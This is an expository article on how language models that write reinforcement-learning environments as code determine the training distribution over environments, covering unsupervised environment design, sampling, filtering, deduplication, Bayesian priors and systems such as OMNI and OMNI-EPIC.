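# The distribution of training environments that a language model writes, and whether it can be measured or controlled

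## Training environments: from chosen parameters to generated code

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The surroundings and the rule that assigns reward together make up the environment. An agent trained in only one environment tends to learn little that applies elsewhere, so researchers usually train across many. Some procedure must then determine how often each environment appears, and these frequencies form a probability distribution over environments.

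For a long time, a person set the distribution of training environments by writing a simulator with adjustable settings and having a computer vary them. More recently, language models have begun to write the environments themselves, as computer programs. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, one language model both writes environments and learns to solve them. Demand explains part of the change. *SPADE* cites reports of major AI laboratories considering environment budgets of more than a billion dollars a year. People write environments slowly, and a language model can produce thousands of them. But a model that writes whole programs has no fixed set of settings to vary, so people can no longer specify the distribution that way.

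### A maze and its free parameters

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to find their way through mazes. Each maze is a grid of 15 × 15 tiles with a border of walls, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles inside. One holds the agent, another holds the goal, and up to 50 more hold walls. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 window of the grid and the direction it faces. It earns nothing until it reaches the goal, when it earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, an agent that arrives on step 50 earns 0.82.

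The usual mathematical description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of actions A, a set of observations O, a set of states S, a transition function 𝒯 that gives the probability of each next state, an observation function I that determines what the agent sees in each state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later reward count for less. Specifying all of these parts defines a single environment, such as a maze with a particular arrangement of walls.

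Dennis and colleagues wanted to describe the whole family of mazes at once. For that they defined the underspecified POMDP, the tuple

⟨A, O, Θ, S, 𝒯, I, R, γ⟩, with 𝒯 : S × A × Θ → Δ(S).

The added element, Θ (theta), is the set of values that the environment's free parameters may take. Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states, so the expression on the right means that the next state depends on the current state, the action and the parameters. Wall positions affect the transition function because an agent that steps into a wall stays where it was.

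Fixing one setting θ from Θ gives an ordinary POMDP. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls such a setting a level. Maze levels differ in where the goal and obstacles are, but share the same movement mechanics and reward rule. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses the example of a car-racing game, where Θ could contain descriptions of the track. The definition also allows the parameters to change at every time step, as when a different extra force pushes a simulated robot at each step. One setting is then a sequence of values.

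The choice of Θ limits which mazes can occur. No maze in this family is larger than 15 × 15 or has more than 50 interior walls, and none has a locked door, a second agent, or any task except reaching the goal. That still leaves about 6 × 10⁴⁷ levels, counting every placement of the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls. In statistical terms, Θ puts an outer limit on the distribution's support, which is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. It does not determine the distribution's mass, the amount of probability that a given set of outcomes carries, so which of the permitted mazes the agent will meet, and how often, remains open.

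### Expected return, regret and the uniform distribution

Let μ be a distribution over levels, so that μ(θ) is the probability of meeting level θ in training. Let π be a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and let U_θ(π) be its return: the discounted sum of reward that it collects on average in level θ. The expected return of the policy under μ is then

$$V_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\left[U_\theta(\pi)\right]=\sum_{\theta}\mu(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi).$$

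Ordinary training raises this number. A level outside the support of μ adds nothing to the sum, and a level with one billionth of the mass adds next to nothing, so the agent gains almost nothing by doing well on either. Dennis and colleagues use a slightly more general object, the environment policy Λ, which assigns each policy a distribution over levels, so the mix of levels can change as the agent improves. A fixed μ is the special case in which Λ assigns every policy the same distribution.

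A low return can mean that the policy is poor or that the level is hard, and return alone does not separate the two. Regret does. It is the gap between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that this policy gets:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=U_\theta(\pi^{*}_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi),$$

where π*_θ is a policy that is optimal for level θ. Leave the discount aside and suppose that the quickest route through a maze takes 25 of the 250 steps, which earns 0.91. An agent that takes 50 steps has a regret of 0.09, and one that never arrives has a regret of 0.91. If walls seal off the goal entirely, nobody can earn anything and the regret is zero. Researchers rarely know the optimal policy for a level, so in practice they estimate regret, for instance from the gap between two agents that train side by side, as in the PAIRED algorithm of Dennis and colleagues.

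The simplest way to fill in μ is domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one over Θ, regardless of what the agent can already do. Dennis and colleagues connect this to the old decision-theory problem of how to choose without knowing the state of the world or how probable each state is. Laplace's answer, the principle of insufficient reason, was to treat all possibilities as equally likely if nothing favours one over another, and take the option with the best average. In domain randomization, the possibilities are the levels in Θ and the options are policies, so following Laplace's principle means choosing a policy that maximises expected return under the uniform distribution.

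The match brings with it a well-known difficulty with the principle, which is that "equally likely" depends on how one describes the possibilities. In the maze, for example, Dennis and colleagues implemented domain randomization by drawing the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls uniformly from the grid. They also tried a different encoding for a neural network that builds mazes, in which the network goes through the 169 tiles from top left to bottom right and at each one places the agent, the goal or a wall, or leaves the tile empty. If it places the agent or the goal a second time, that object moves to the new tile.

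Making all four actions equally likely at every tile is also a uniform rule. But the agent starts at the last tile where "place the agent" came up, which is in the bottom row about 98 times in 100, and the same holds for the goal. A policy could score well in such mazes by searching the bottom right corner and never learn to look for a goal elsewhere, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Dennis and colleagues found that maze-building networks with this encoding did far worse, with agents solving mazes whose shortest path was about 2 steps, against about 15 with the other encoding. They suspect that a freshly initialised network, which acts more or less at random, produced too many impossible mazes to learn from.

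Even under the better encoding, uniform sampling rarely produces the kind of level that a designer has in mind. Fifty walls placed at random rarely line up into corridors. One of the tests was a simple four-room layout, which is within the training distribution but very unlikely to arise from random placement. In two harder, hand-designed tests, a labyrinth and a maze, agents trained with domain randomization solved none of the trials.

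Averaging has another drawback, which Dennis and colleagues illustrate with an invented game. The game has five levels, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. One cautious policy gets 75 in every level. Five bold policies each get 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Under the uniform distribution each bold policy averages 80, so the principle of insufficient reason selects one of them, even though it fails in one level and the cautious policy succeeds in all five. Reweighting the levels does not help, because the mean of the five bold policies' expected returns is always 80, so at least one of them beats the cautious policy. The cautious policy is better when judged by worst-case regret, which is 25 for it and 100 for each bold policy. Maximizing average return under a fixed distribution, uniform or not, therefore cannot express every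 reasonable preference about how an agent should behave.

Domain randomization is still useful, mainly because anyone can read the distribution from the simulator's code, notice that the start is always in the bottom row, and change that.

### A program in place of a parameter setting

Most research code presents an environment to an agent through the same small interface. OpenAI's Gym library made this interface standard, and *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that succeeded it. Its two main functions are reset and step. Reset begins an episode by drawing a starting state and returning the first observation. Step takes an action, computes the next state, and returns a new observation, a reward, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. The programmer also declares which observations and actions are valid.

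When a language model writes the environment, it writes these functions. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, had the model write reset and step, along with separate functions for the reward and for termination. For the maze, reset would lay out the walls and put the agent on its starting tile, and step would move the agent forward unless a wall blocked it. The reward function would return 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) on arrival and zero before that, and the termination function would return "true" once the agent stood on the goal. Together, the four functions define every part of a POMDP except the discount factor, which belongs to the training algorithm.

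Liu and colleagues show a program in the format their system uses, a word-guessing game about twenty lines long. Its reset function picks a secret word from a list of four: "spade", "trace", "lemon" and "graph". Its step function compares a guess with the secret word, marks each letter as correct, misplaced or absent, and gives a reward of 1 for the right word. A correct guess terminates the episode. If the sixth guess is wrong, a turn limit ends the episode, which Gymnasium calls truncation (a different meaning from the truncation of probabilities described below).

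In the framework of Dennis and colleagues, a designer would probably have made the secret word a free parameter and specified which words were allowed. Here the list of words is part of the program's text, as are the limit of six guesses and the decision to make a word game. A language model that writes such a program decides all of these, along with how much randomness the program contains.

*Agent2World* (2025) prompts the model to write a complete Python class in a single file, with reset and step functions, explicit definitions of the states, actions and observations, and a seed that makes random draws repeatable. These requirements concern form, and many different worlds would satisfy them. SPADE's prompt also names a domain, and the model receives documents from a large text corpus as raw material.

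The model writes the program one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how each token is chosen. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens, or a line or two of code, which is far more than the number of mazes in Θ. Early tokens also affect the probabilities of all later ones, so a model that has named a class "WordleEnv" is unlikely to go on to write a maze.

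Temperature is a setting of the decoding procedure, which divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and values near zero make the procedure pick the most probable token almost every time. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1 would have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2.

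Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p, such as 0.9, and samples from that set. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced it to cut off the long tail of improbable tokens, because sampling from that tail lowers the quality of generated text. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that top-p keeps a different set of tokens when applied after temperature scaling than before it, because temperature changes the probabilities.

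Liu and colleagues present the move to code as a way past the designer's limits. A program can express any computable Markov decision process, so the model can write environments that no hand-made parameterization would allow. It can now add a locked door or a fifty-first wall. In the terms of Dennis and colleagues, Θ is now any program the model may write.

The old default, a uniform distribution, also stops working. An infinite set of programs has no uniform distribution, because equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. Capping program length makes one possible in principle, but nearly every string of tokens is gibberish, so a uniform draw would almost never yield an environment that runs. Laplace's principle therefore gives no usable distribution, and no designer has supplied another. Yet training still draws some programs often, others rarely and most never, and the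 expected return that the agent maximises still depends on this distribution, μ. This leaves open what determines μ if nobody chose it.

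## How weights, prompts and filters define a distribution over environments

When a language model writes the environments, μ results from a five-stage pipeline. The model, acting as the generator, writes a program text. Many different texts can define the same environment, so the environment's probability is the sum of theirs. A filter discards programs that do not work, a further check discards near-copies, and the training algorithm uses some of the remaining programs more often than others. A formula describes how each stage changes the distribution. The formulas for the first three stages are adapted from work on code generation for purposes other than training environments. The formulas for the last two, and the chain that links all five, are elementary probability and are not taken from any paper.

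### The probability of a program text

Let φ stand for the generator's weights, c for the prompt and T for the temperature. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the text so far:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{|x|+1}p_{\varphi,T}(x_t\mid c,x_{<t}).$$

The extra factor at the end is the probability that the text stops there. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from the same product, without the temperature, and uses a language model to recover an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes generation itself as a random program that draws the tokens, parses them as code and runs the result. A prompt then defines a distribution over programs and over what happens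 when they run.

Small differences in token probabilities compound over a whole program. Suppose a program depends on twenty independent choices between two options, and the likelier option has a probability of 0.8 each time. The most common program then has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the likelier option's probability to 0.67 and that program's probability to about 0.03%.

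Many models write out reasoning before the code. The probability of the code is then a sum over every piece of reasoning that could have come before it, and that sum has far too many terms to compute. Chan and Cotterell instead use the probability of the code block alone, without the reasoning or the temperature, and accept that this makes their weights approximate.

Converting scores to probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so without truncation the support contains every program that fits within the length limit. Liu and colleagues are right that code escapes the designer's limits, but a program in the support may never appear in training. A program that needs five tokens of probability 0.001 each, with every other token certain, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so a run that uses a million programs will almost certainly not include it. Top-p truncation removes from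 the support any program that needs a token outside the permitted set at any point.

### From texts to environments

An agent meets only the observations and rewards that a program produces. Renaming a variable gives a different text and the same environment. Write [x] for the environment that text x defines. The probability of an environment e is the sum over all the texts that define it:

$$q(e)=\sum_{x:\,[x]=e}p(x\mid c).$$

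The distribution q is the pushforward of p, which results from drawing a text and recording only which environment it defines. Texts that define the same environment form a behavioural equivalence class. Texts that do not parse define no environment, so q sums to less than 1 at this point.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum over equivalent programs to address program aliasing, in which a model's probability is split across texts that do the same thing. Because of this split, the most likely text may not have the most likely behavior. Suppose a thousand texts define game A, each with a probability of 0.0001, and a single text with a probability of 0.001 defines game B. The text for B is ten times as likely as any one text for A, but the model writes game A a hundred times as often.

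Computing the sum requires knowing which texts are equivalent, and Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out any general procedure for deciding that. Chan and Cotterell instead run programs on a sample of inputs and treat two as the same if their outputs match on all of them. They also bound the error. For example, if a program with a prior probability of 0.01 matches the target on 256 random inputs, then with 95% confidence it differs from the target on no more than about 3% of inputs.

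This test is harder to apply to environments for two reasons. First, an input is now a sequence of actions, and random actions rarely reach the interesting states. In a large maze, random play may never find the goal, so the test would treat two mazes with the same walls but opposite rewards at the goal as the same environment. Second, environments can be random, whereas Chan and Cotterell assume deterministic programs. Reordering the four secret words in the word-guessing game doesn't change the environment, because each word still comes up a quarter of the time. But when run with the same random seed, the two versions may pick different words, and the test would treat them as different environments.

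Menet and colleagues also define a softer comparison, in which the similarity of two programs is the average share of test outputs on which they agree, raised to a power s. Two programs that agree on 95% of outputs have a similarity of 0.95 when s is 1, 0.60 when s is 10, and less than 0.01 when s is 100. As s grows without limit, only exact agreement counts, and the measure reduces to the strict classes. The number of distinct environments a generator has written therefore depends on the choice of s, which matters when a pipeline deletes duplicates.

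### What the filter does to the shares

An executability filter runs automatic checks and discards programs that crash, cannot be solved or score wrongly. Let F be the set of texts that pass. If the pipeline throws each failure away and draws again from scratch, the accepted environments follow the conditional distribution

$$q_F(e)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x\in F,\;[x]=e}p(x\mid c),\qquad Z=\sum_{x\in F}p(x\mid c).$$

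Garg and colleagues have an instruction for this operation, "observe", which keeps only the runs where a stated condition holds and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The share of a broad kind of environment after filtering depends on each kind's mass m, which includes failed attempts, and its pass rate a. The share is m × a for that kind, divided by the sum of m × a over all kinds.

This example uses invented figures for a generator that writes four kinds of environment. Mazes with moving walls have the lowest pass rate, which is plausible because the walls can close off the goal.

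| Kind | Generator's mass | Pass rate | Share after filtering | Chance of appearing in 100 accepted draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with fixed walls | 0.60 | 0.9 | 74.5% | over 99.9% |
| Word puzzles | 0.25 | 0.6 | 20.7% | over 99.9% |
| Card games with hidden hands | 0.10 | 0.3 | 4.1% | 98.5% |
| Mazes with moving walls | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 50% |

The filter checks only whether programs work and leaves the support unchanged, but it changes how common each kind of program is. Fixed mazes were 12 times as common as moving ones before filtering and are 108 times as common after it. The effective number, which is the exponential of the entropy, falls from 2.8 to 2.0. It gives the number of equally likely kinds that would have the same entropy. The chance that 100 draws include at least one moving maze falls from 99.4% to about 50%.

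The formula no longer holds when a pipeline repairs failures instead of discarding them, as many do. In *Octax* (2025), for instance, a system of simple arcade games for reinforcement learning, a language model writes a game's code and revises it using the compiler's error messages until it compiles. Menet and colleagues model this kind of loop as approximate Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. The generator's next attempt depends on what it has learned about how failed code usually leads to working code, so its distribution differs from the original one restricted to programs that pass.

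If every repair eventually succeeds and keeps the environment's kind, the four shares return to 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. If every repair instead turns the broken program into a plain fixed maze, the shares become 81.5%, 15%, 3% and 0.5%, a narrower distribution than simple filtering produces. Error messages cannot determine which of these happens. Menet and colleagues prove that an ambiguous task description limits what any amount of such feedback can achieve, because running a program never reveals what the description left out.

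### Deduplication and the archive

Deduplication needs a similarity rule, which divides environments into groups. Suppose that the pipeline keeps the first accepted environment from each group C and discards the rest. After n independent accepted draws, the chance that the pool contains a member of C is

$$P(C\text{ in pool})=1-\bigl(1-q_F(C)\bigr)^{n}.$$

If each of the four kinds is one group, then 100 draws give a pool of three or four environments, in equal shares. Moving mazes go from 0.7% of the accepted programs to either 25% of the pool or none of it. Fixed mazes fall from 74.5% to 25% or 33%. As n grows, every group with nonzero probability eventually enters the pool, so in the limit the pool depends only on the support. The generator's frequencies then affect only how many draws this takes.

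The similarity rule now determines the shares, as the frequencies did before. Suppose that a finer rule distinguishes 12 sorts of fixed maze, 4 sorts of word puzzle, 2 sorts of card game and 1 sort of moving maze. Once all 19 have appeared, the shares are 63%, 21%, 11% and 5%, which are close to the generator's original figures and far from equal. As with Laplace's principle, the result depends on how the possibilities are described, and whoever writes the similarity rule chooses that description.

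Under rules based on a similarity threshold, the same set of programs can also give different pools depending on the order in which they arrive. For example, program B may be similar enough to both A and C to count as a copy of either, while A and C are too different to count as copies of each other. The pool then keeps A and C if the programs arrive in the order A, B, C, but only B if B arrives first.

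All of this assumed independent draws. Garg and colleagues note that k independent programs take k separate requests to the language model. Their own cheaper method, which redraws only some digits and operators inside a finished program, gives samples that share all their other tokens. A more common way to lose independence is to show the generator its archive, the stored set of environments that it has already produced. The *Octax* pipeline does this, adding each new description and the game just generated to the prompt before the next round. The probability of a sequence of programs is then

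$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid c,A_{i-1}),$$

where A with subscript i − 1 is the archive before draw i. The prompt is different each time, so there is no single q from which all the programs come, and the formula for 100 draws no longer applies.

The Pólya urn shows how much early draws can matter. It starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Over many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A generator that imitated its archive in this way could produce mostly mazes in one run and mostly card games in the next, from the same weights and opening prompt. An instruction to write something unlike the archive would work against this reinforcement. In both cases, earlier environments influence later ones, so the probability has to be defined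 for the whole pool.

### The weights that training adds

Given a pool D, the training algorithm still has to choose an environment for each episode. If it gives environment e the weight w(e), then

$$\mu(e)=\frac{w(e)}{\sum_{e'\in D}w(e')}\quad\text{for } e\in D,\qquad \mu(e)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Equal weights leave the pool as it is. If the weights depend on how well the policy is doing, μ changes as the policy learns, and it becomes an environment policy in the sense of Dennis and colleagues rather than a fixed distribution.

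Weights can also undo the filter's effect on the mix of environments. Without deduplication, giving each accepted environment a weight of 1 divided by its kind's pass rate restores the original 60, 25, 10 and 5% on average. But 100 accepted programs contain, on average, only 0.7 moving mazes. Half the time there are none, and weights can't restore a kind that is missing from the pool. When there is exactly one, it gets all the weight for its kind, and the agent may memorize it.

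### Why the result acts as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a set of probabilities over hypotheses before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the updated set afterwards. μ resembles a prior in form, because expected return is an average over environments weighted by μ. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that an agent with memory that maximizes this average also behaves as if μ were its prior and it updated that prior by Bayes' rule.

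Nobody has to program the rule into the agent, because it comes from the way training draws its episodes. Let h be a history, meaning everything the agent has done and seen so far in an episode. Training draws an environment, hides its identity and lets the agent act. Among all the episodes that reach history h, environment e occurs in proportion to

$$\mu(e\mid h)\;\propto\;\mu(e)\,P(h\mid e),$$

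where P(h | e) is the probability that e answers the agent's actions with the observations in h. This is Bayes' rule. The agent has to choose one way of acting for all of these episodes, since it cannot tell them apart, and the choice with the best average is the best one under the posterior.

In the four-kind example, suppose an agent starts in a maze and cannot yet see whether the walls move. A short route through a gap earns 1 if the walls are fixed and 0 if they move. A longer route earns 0.95 in both cases. Under the generator's original masses, the chance that the walls are fixed is 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or 92%, so the long route is better. After filtering, the chance is 99%, and the short route is better. With one environment of each kind in the pool, the chance is 50%, and the long route is much better. The maze and the reward are the same in all three cases. The best policy changes because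 a check for broken code and a rule about duplicates change the probability that the walls are fixed.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effect with coins. If training draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, the best prediction after n flips with k heads gives the next flip a (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) probability of heads. After a single flip that lands heads, that probability is 2/3. The researchers trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on sequences of ten flips. Its memory states formed nearly the same pattern as the head and tail counts in the exact solution.

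Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits (slot-machine problems with two levers). The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions. The test required tasks whose Bayesian solutions can be calculated, so although it is good evidence for the mechanism, it is weak evidence about an agent trained on thousands of generated programs.

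One condition is that the agent must be able to use what happened earlier in the episode. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the agent can try four possible answers in turn, each correct with probability 1/4. A policy that ignores the reward history has an expected reward of at most 1/4, while one that eliminates wrong answers always gets 1. They also point out that ordinary reinforcement learning can reach its optimum by memorizing solutions to the training problems, which leaves the policy with no useful beliefs about new ones.

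Training must also come close to the best possible policy, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) similarly argues that, for transformers that learn to predict the best action from a record of past interactions, the Bayesian result relies on a sufficiently expressive model and unlimited pretraining data. A finite pool adds more uncertainty. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) argues that an agent trained on a limited set of situations cannot know which of the worlds consistent with them it will face afterwards. Taken literally, the formula gives zero probability to every environment outside the pool. A real network's behavior in those environments depends on how it generalizes, which μ does not determine.

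Still, papers often equate the prior with the training distribution. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), for example, defines its prior this way and treats any mismatch with deployment as a separate source of bias.

### When the weights change behaviour

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the example of a self-driving car to explain when a shift in μ matters. Ice is rare on real roads and hard to see in advance. A training scheme that favours difficult levels will include many icy ones, and the resulting policy drives slowly in fine weather, as if ice were common. If the car could see the ice, the extra icy levels would do no harm, because the posterior probability of ice would be 0 or 1 whatever the prior was.

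Changing the weights does not change the optimal policy if the history identifies the environment and the training distribution gives some probability to everything that can occur in deployment. In the maze example, none of the percentages would matter if the agent could see the moving walls. Jiang and colleagues also propose a correction for hidden features such as ice, but it requires knowing how often those features occur in reality. A car company can measure how often ice occurs, but it is unclear what the true frequencies would refer to for a pool of invented games.

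This result concerns optimal policies, and training may not reach one. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a study of language model agents, analyses a small case with two contexts, each with its own correct action, in which the agent can see which context it is in. The policy learns to use the context if the two are sufficiently balanced. The paper proves that if one is too common, the policy comes to prefer that context's action in both and generalizes poorly. So an uneven μ can affect the trained policy even where, by Bayes' rule, it would not affect the optimal one.

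Evidence can correct a bad prior, but how quickly depends on how much probability the prior gave the truth. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior settles on the true task at a rate that depends on the pretraining distribution. A low prior does little damage when the only goal is prediction. Ortega and colleagues cite a bound showing that a Bayesian predictor's total excess loss is at most log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the prior probability of the truth. If that probability was one in a billion, the predictor loses at most about 30 bits over its lifetime.

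An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because its actions determine which evidence it gets. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior that gives every computable environment positive probability. For any computable policy π, they construct such a prior under which AIXI follows π.

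The construction adds a trap to an ordinary universal prior. The trap behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. If the trap has a weight of 91% and the ordinary mixture 9%, and lifetime reward ranges from 0 to 1, the expected reward for departing from π is at most 0.09. The agent therefore follows π as long as the expected reward for following it is above 0.1. Meanwhile, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their weights never change and the agent never finds out that the trap was not real.

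A milder version of that trap can arise without anyone designing it, although nobody expects a language model to write the original, and the proof is about an idealized agent. If nearly all generated mazes end the episode when the agent steps on a dark tile, the best policy is to avoid dark tiles, and an agent that learns this policy will keep avoiding them after deployment, even when they are harmless. Extra exploration helps, as Leike and Hutter say and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats, but it has to come from outside the prior. A generator that can write any environment therefore offers little protection if it almost never writes the ones that would correct the agent's behavior.

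### A prior with no agreed standard

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly not studied which distribution over environments would be a good one. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) calls this the field's missing prior. Theory already shows that transformers can learn to carry out near-optimal learning algorithms, but the studies the paper reviews used tasks from hand-picked families, and none of them addressed which distribution over environments would make pretraining optimal.

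A language model supplies an informative candidate for the distribution over environments. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives a model recorded observations from an unknown environment and has it write that environment as code. The method partly recovered some environments from the recordings and the model's prior alone, while others needed hints about their structure. The model's knowledge is uneven, as expected, since nobody designed its distribution for this purpose.

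Chan and Cotterell measured how well calibrated such a prior is, using 1,114 Python functions from an existing benchmark. For all six models they tested, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the class of programs with the highest prior probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. They note that people may not find the benchmark's functions plausible, and that the prior might look better on functions that people do. Measuring calibration always requires a reference set. For training environments, researchers disagree about whether that set should come from the language model itself, from corrections to its output, from the agent's progress or from a human designer.

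## The view that the model's own distribution is a good starting point

Some researchers think that training on human text makes a language model a good source of environments. The view comes from work on open-endedness, which aims to build systems that find and learn new tasks indefinitely. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues made the basic argument in *OMNI* (2023). Faldor and colleagues, including Zhang and Jeff Clune from the *OMNI* team, then extended it to environments that a model writes as code.

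### Learnable but pointless tasks

A system that can set any task will mostly set bad ones. Many are too hard for the agent, and a training algorithm can skip those by tracking learning progress, which is the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. But countless other tasks are learnable and not worth learning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways.

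Researchers have tried to exclude such tasks with formulas for novelty or diversity, but an agent can score well on these by producing results that differ only superficially. People can usually tell an interesting task from a dull one without a formula, and they write about both. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model trained on this writing has learned the distinction well enough to choose tasks for an agent.

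They first tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They picked 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always fails. Uniform sampling from this set picks an impossible task 91% of the time and an interesting one 1.3% of the time. OMNI instead weights each task by learning progress, and multiplies the weight by 0.001 if GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, labels the task boring. If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 possible tasks, this multiplier would raise the share of interesting ones from 14% to 99%.

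The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, in Crafter and two other settings.

| Setting | Tasks available | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | Learning progress plus language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 105 possible, 1,023 impossible | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (a grid world with keys, balls and doors) | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (a simulated kitchen) | unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

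In Crafter, most of the extra tasks that the agent learned were boring ones, although the filter rarely selected those. Filtering for interest therefore didn't stop the agent from learning everyday skills, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood needs little further training to collect seven. The filter also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", which is a simple case of recognizing that two tasks require the same behaviour.

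But the researchers decided what counted as boring, and they built the boring tasks out of the interesting ones. The Crafter result is therefore good evidence that a language model can spot repetition, but weak evidence that it can rank tasks that have little in common.

The kitchen experiment is closer to the real problem because GPT-4 invented the tasks. The two baselines used random combinations of up to ten steps, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink, then slicing the bread. GPT-4 could propose a task as easy as finding the coffee machine. Some of its lead over the baselines must come from proposing easier tasks, although choosing tasks of a suitable difficulty is part of what its defenders want it to do.

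### Darwin completeness

Earlier open-ended systems drew their tasks from a parameter space and eventually ran out of new ones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Novelty still began to level off after about a month of training, which the paper attributes partly to the limited richness of the task space.

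These systems lack what Clune calls Darwin completeness, the ability to generate any possible learning environment. Faldor and colleagues argue that code can provide it, on much the same grounds as Liu and colleagues. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation given enough time and memory, so a model could even write a new simulator if the existing ones were too limited.

This argument is about the distribution's support, meaning which environments are possible, and leaves open how likely each one is. Faldor and colleagues warn that a search through every possible environment might endlessly turn up trivial, redundant or overly complex tasks, and note that evolution needed billions of years to produce intelligence. Their case therefore relies on code to make every environment possible and on the model's sense of what is interesting to make the worthwhile ones likely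 enough to find.

### The OMNI-EPIC loop

OMNI-EPIC, the system that Faldor and colleagues built on this idea, starts with an archive of three short task descriptions, one of which is to cross a bridge with gaps. Each round adds at most one task to the archive, in the following steps.

1. **Task proposal.** The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves similar ones, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed. It shows these to Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, and asks for a new task that is both learnable and interesting.
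2. **Code.** The same model writes the environment in Python, along with a function that checks for success. If the code doesn't compile, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times. After that, the system drops the task.
3. **Interestingness check.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If it finds nothing interestingly new, the system discards the task.
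4. **Training.** A simulated wheeled robot practises the task for two million time steps, which takes about an hour. It starts from the policy that an earlier robot learned on the most similar solved task.
5. **Success check.** If the robot passes, the task enters the archive as learned. If not, a model can revise the task, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the layout. A task that the robot still can't learn enters the archive as failed.

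In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the generator then proposed a bridge with both. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. So the archive gives the generator information about what these particular robots can do, which was not in its training data.

Faldor and colleagues ran the generator for 200 iterations to show what it does over a longer period. They simulated the learning by skipping the training and assuming that every task succeeded. None of the starting tasks had moving objects, but many later ones did, such as sliding platforms or a ball to kick past moving obstacles. Others involved buttons and levers.

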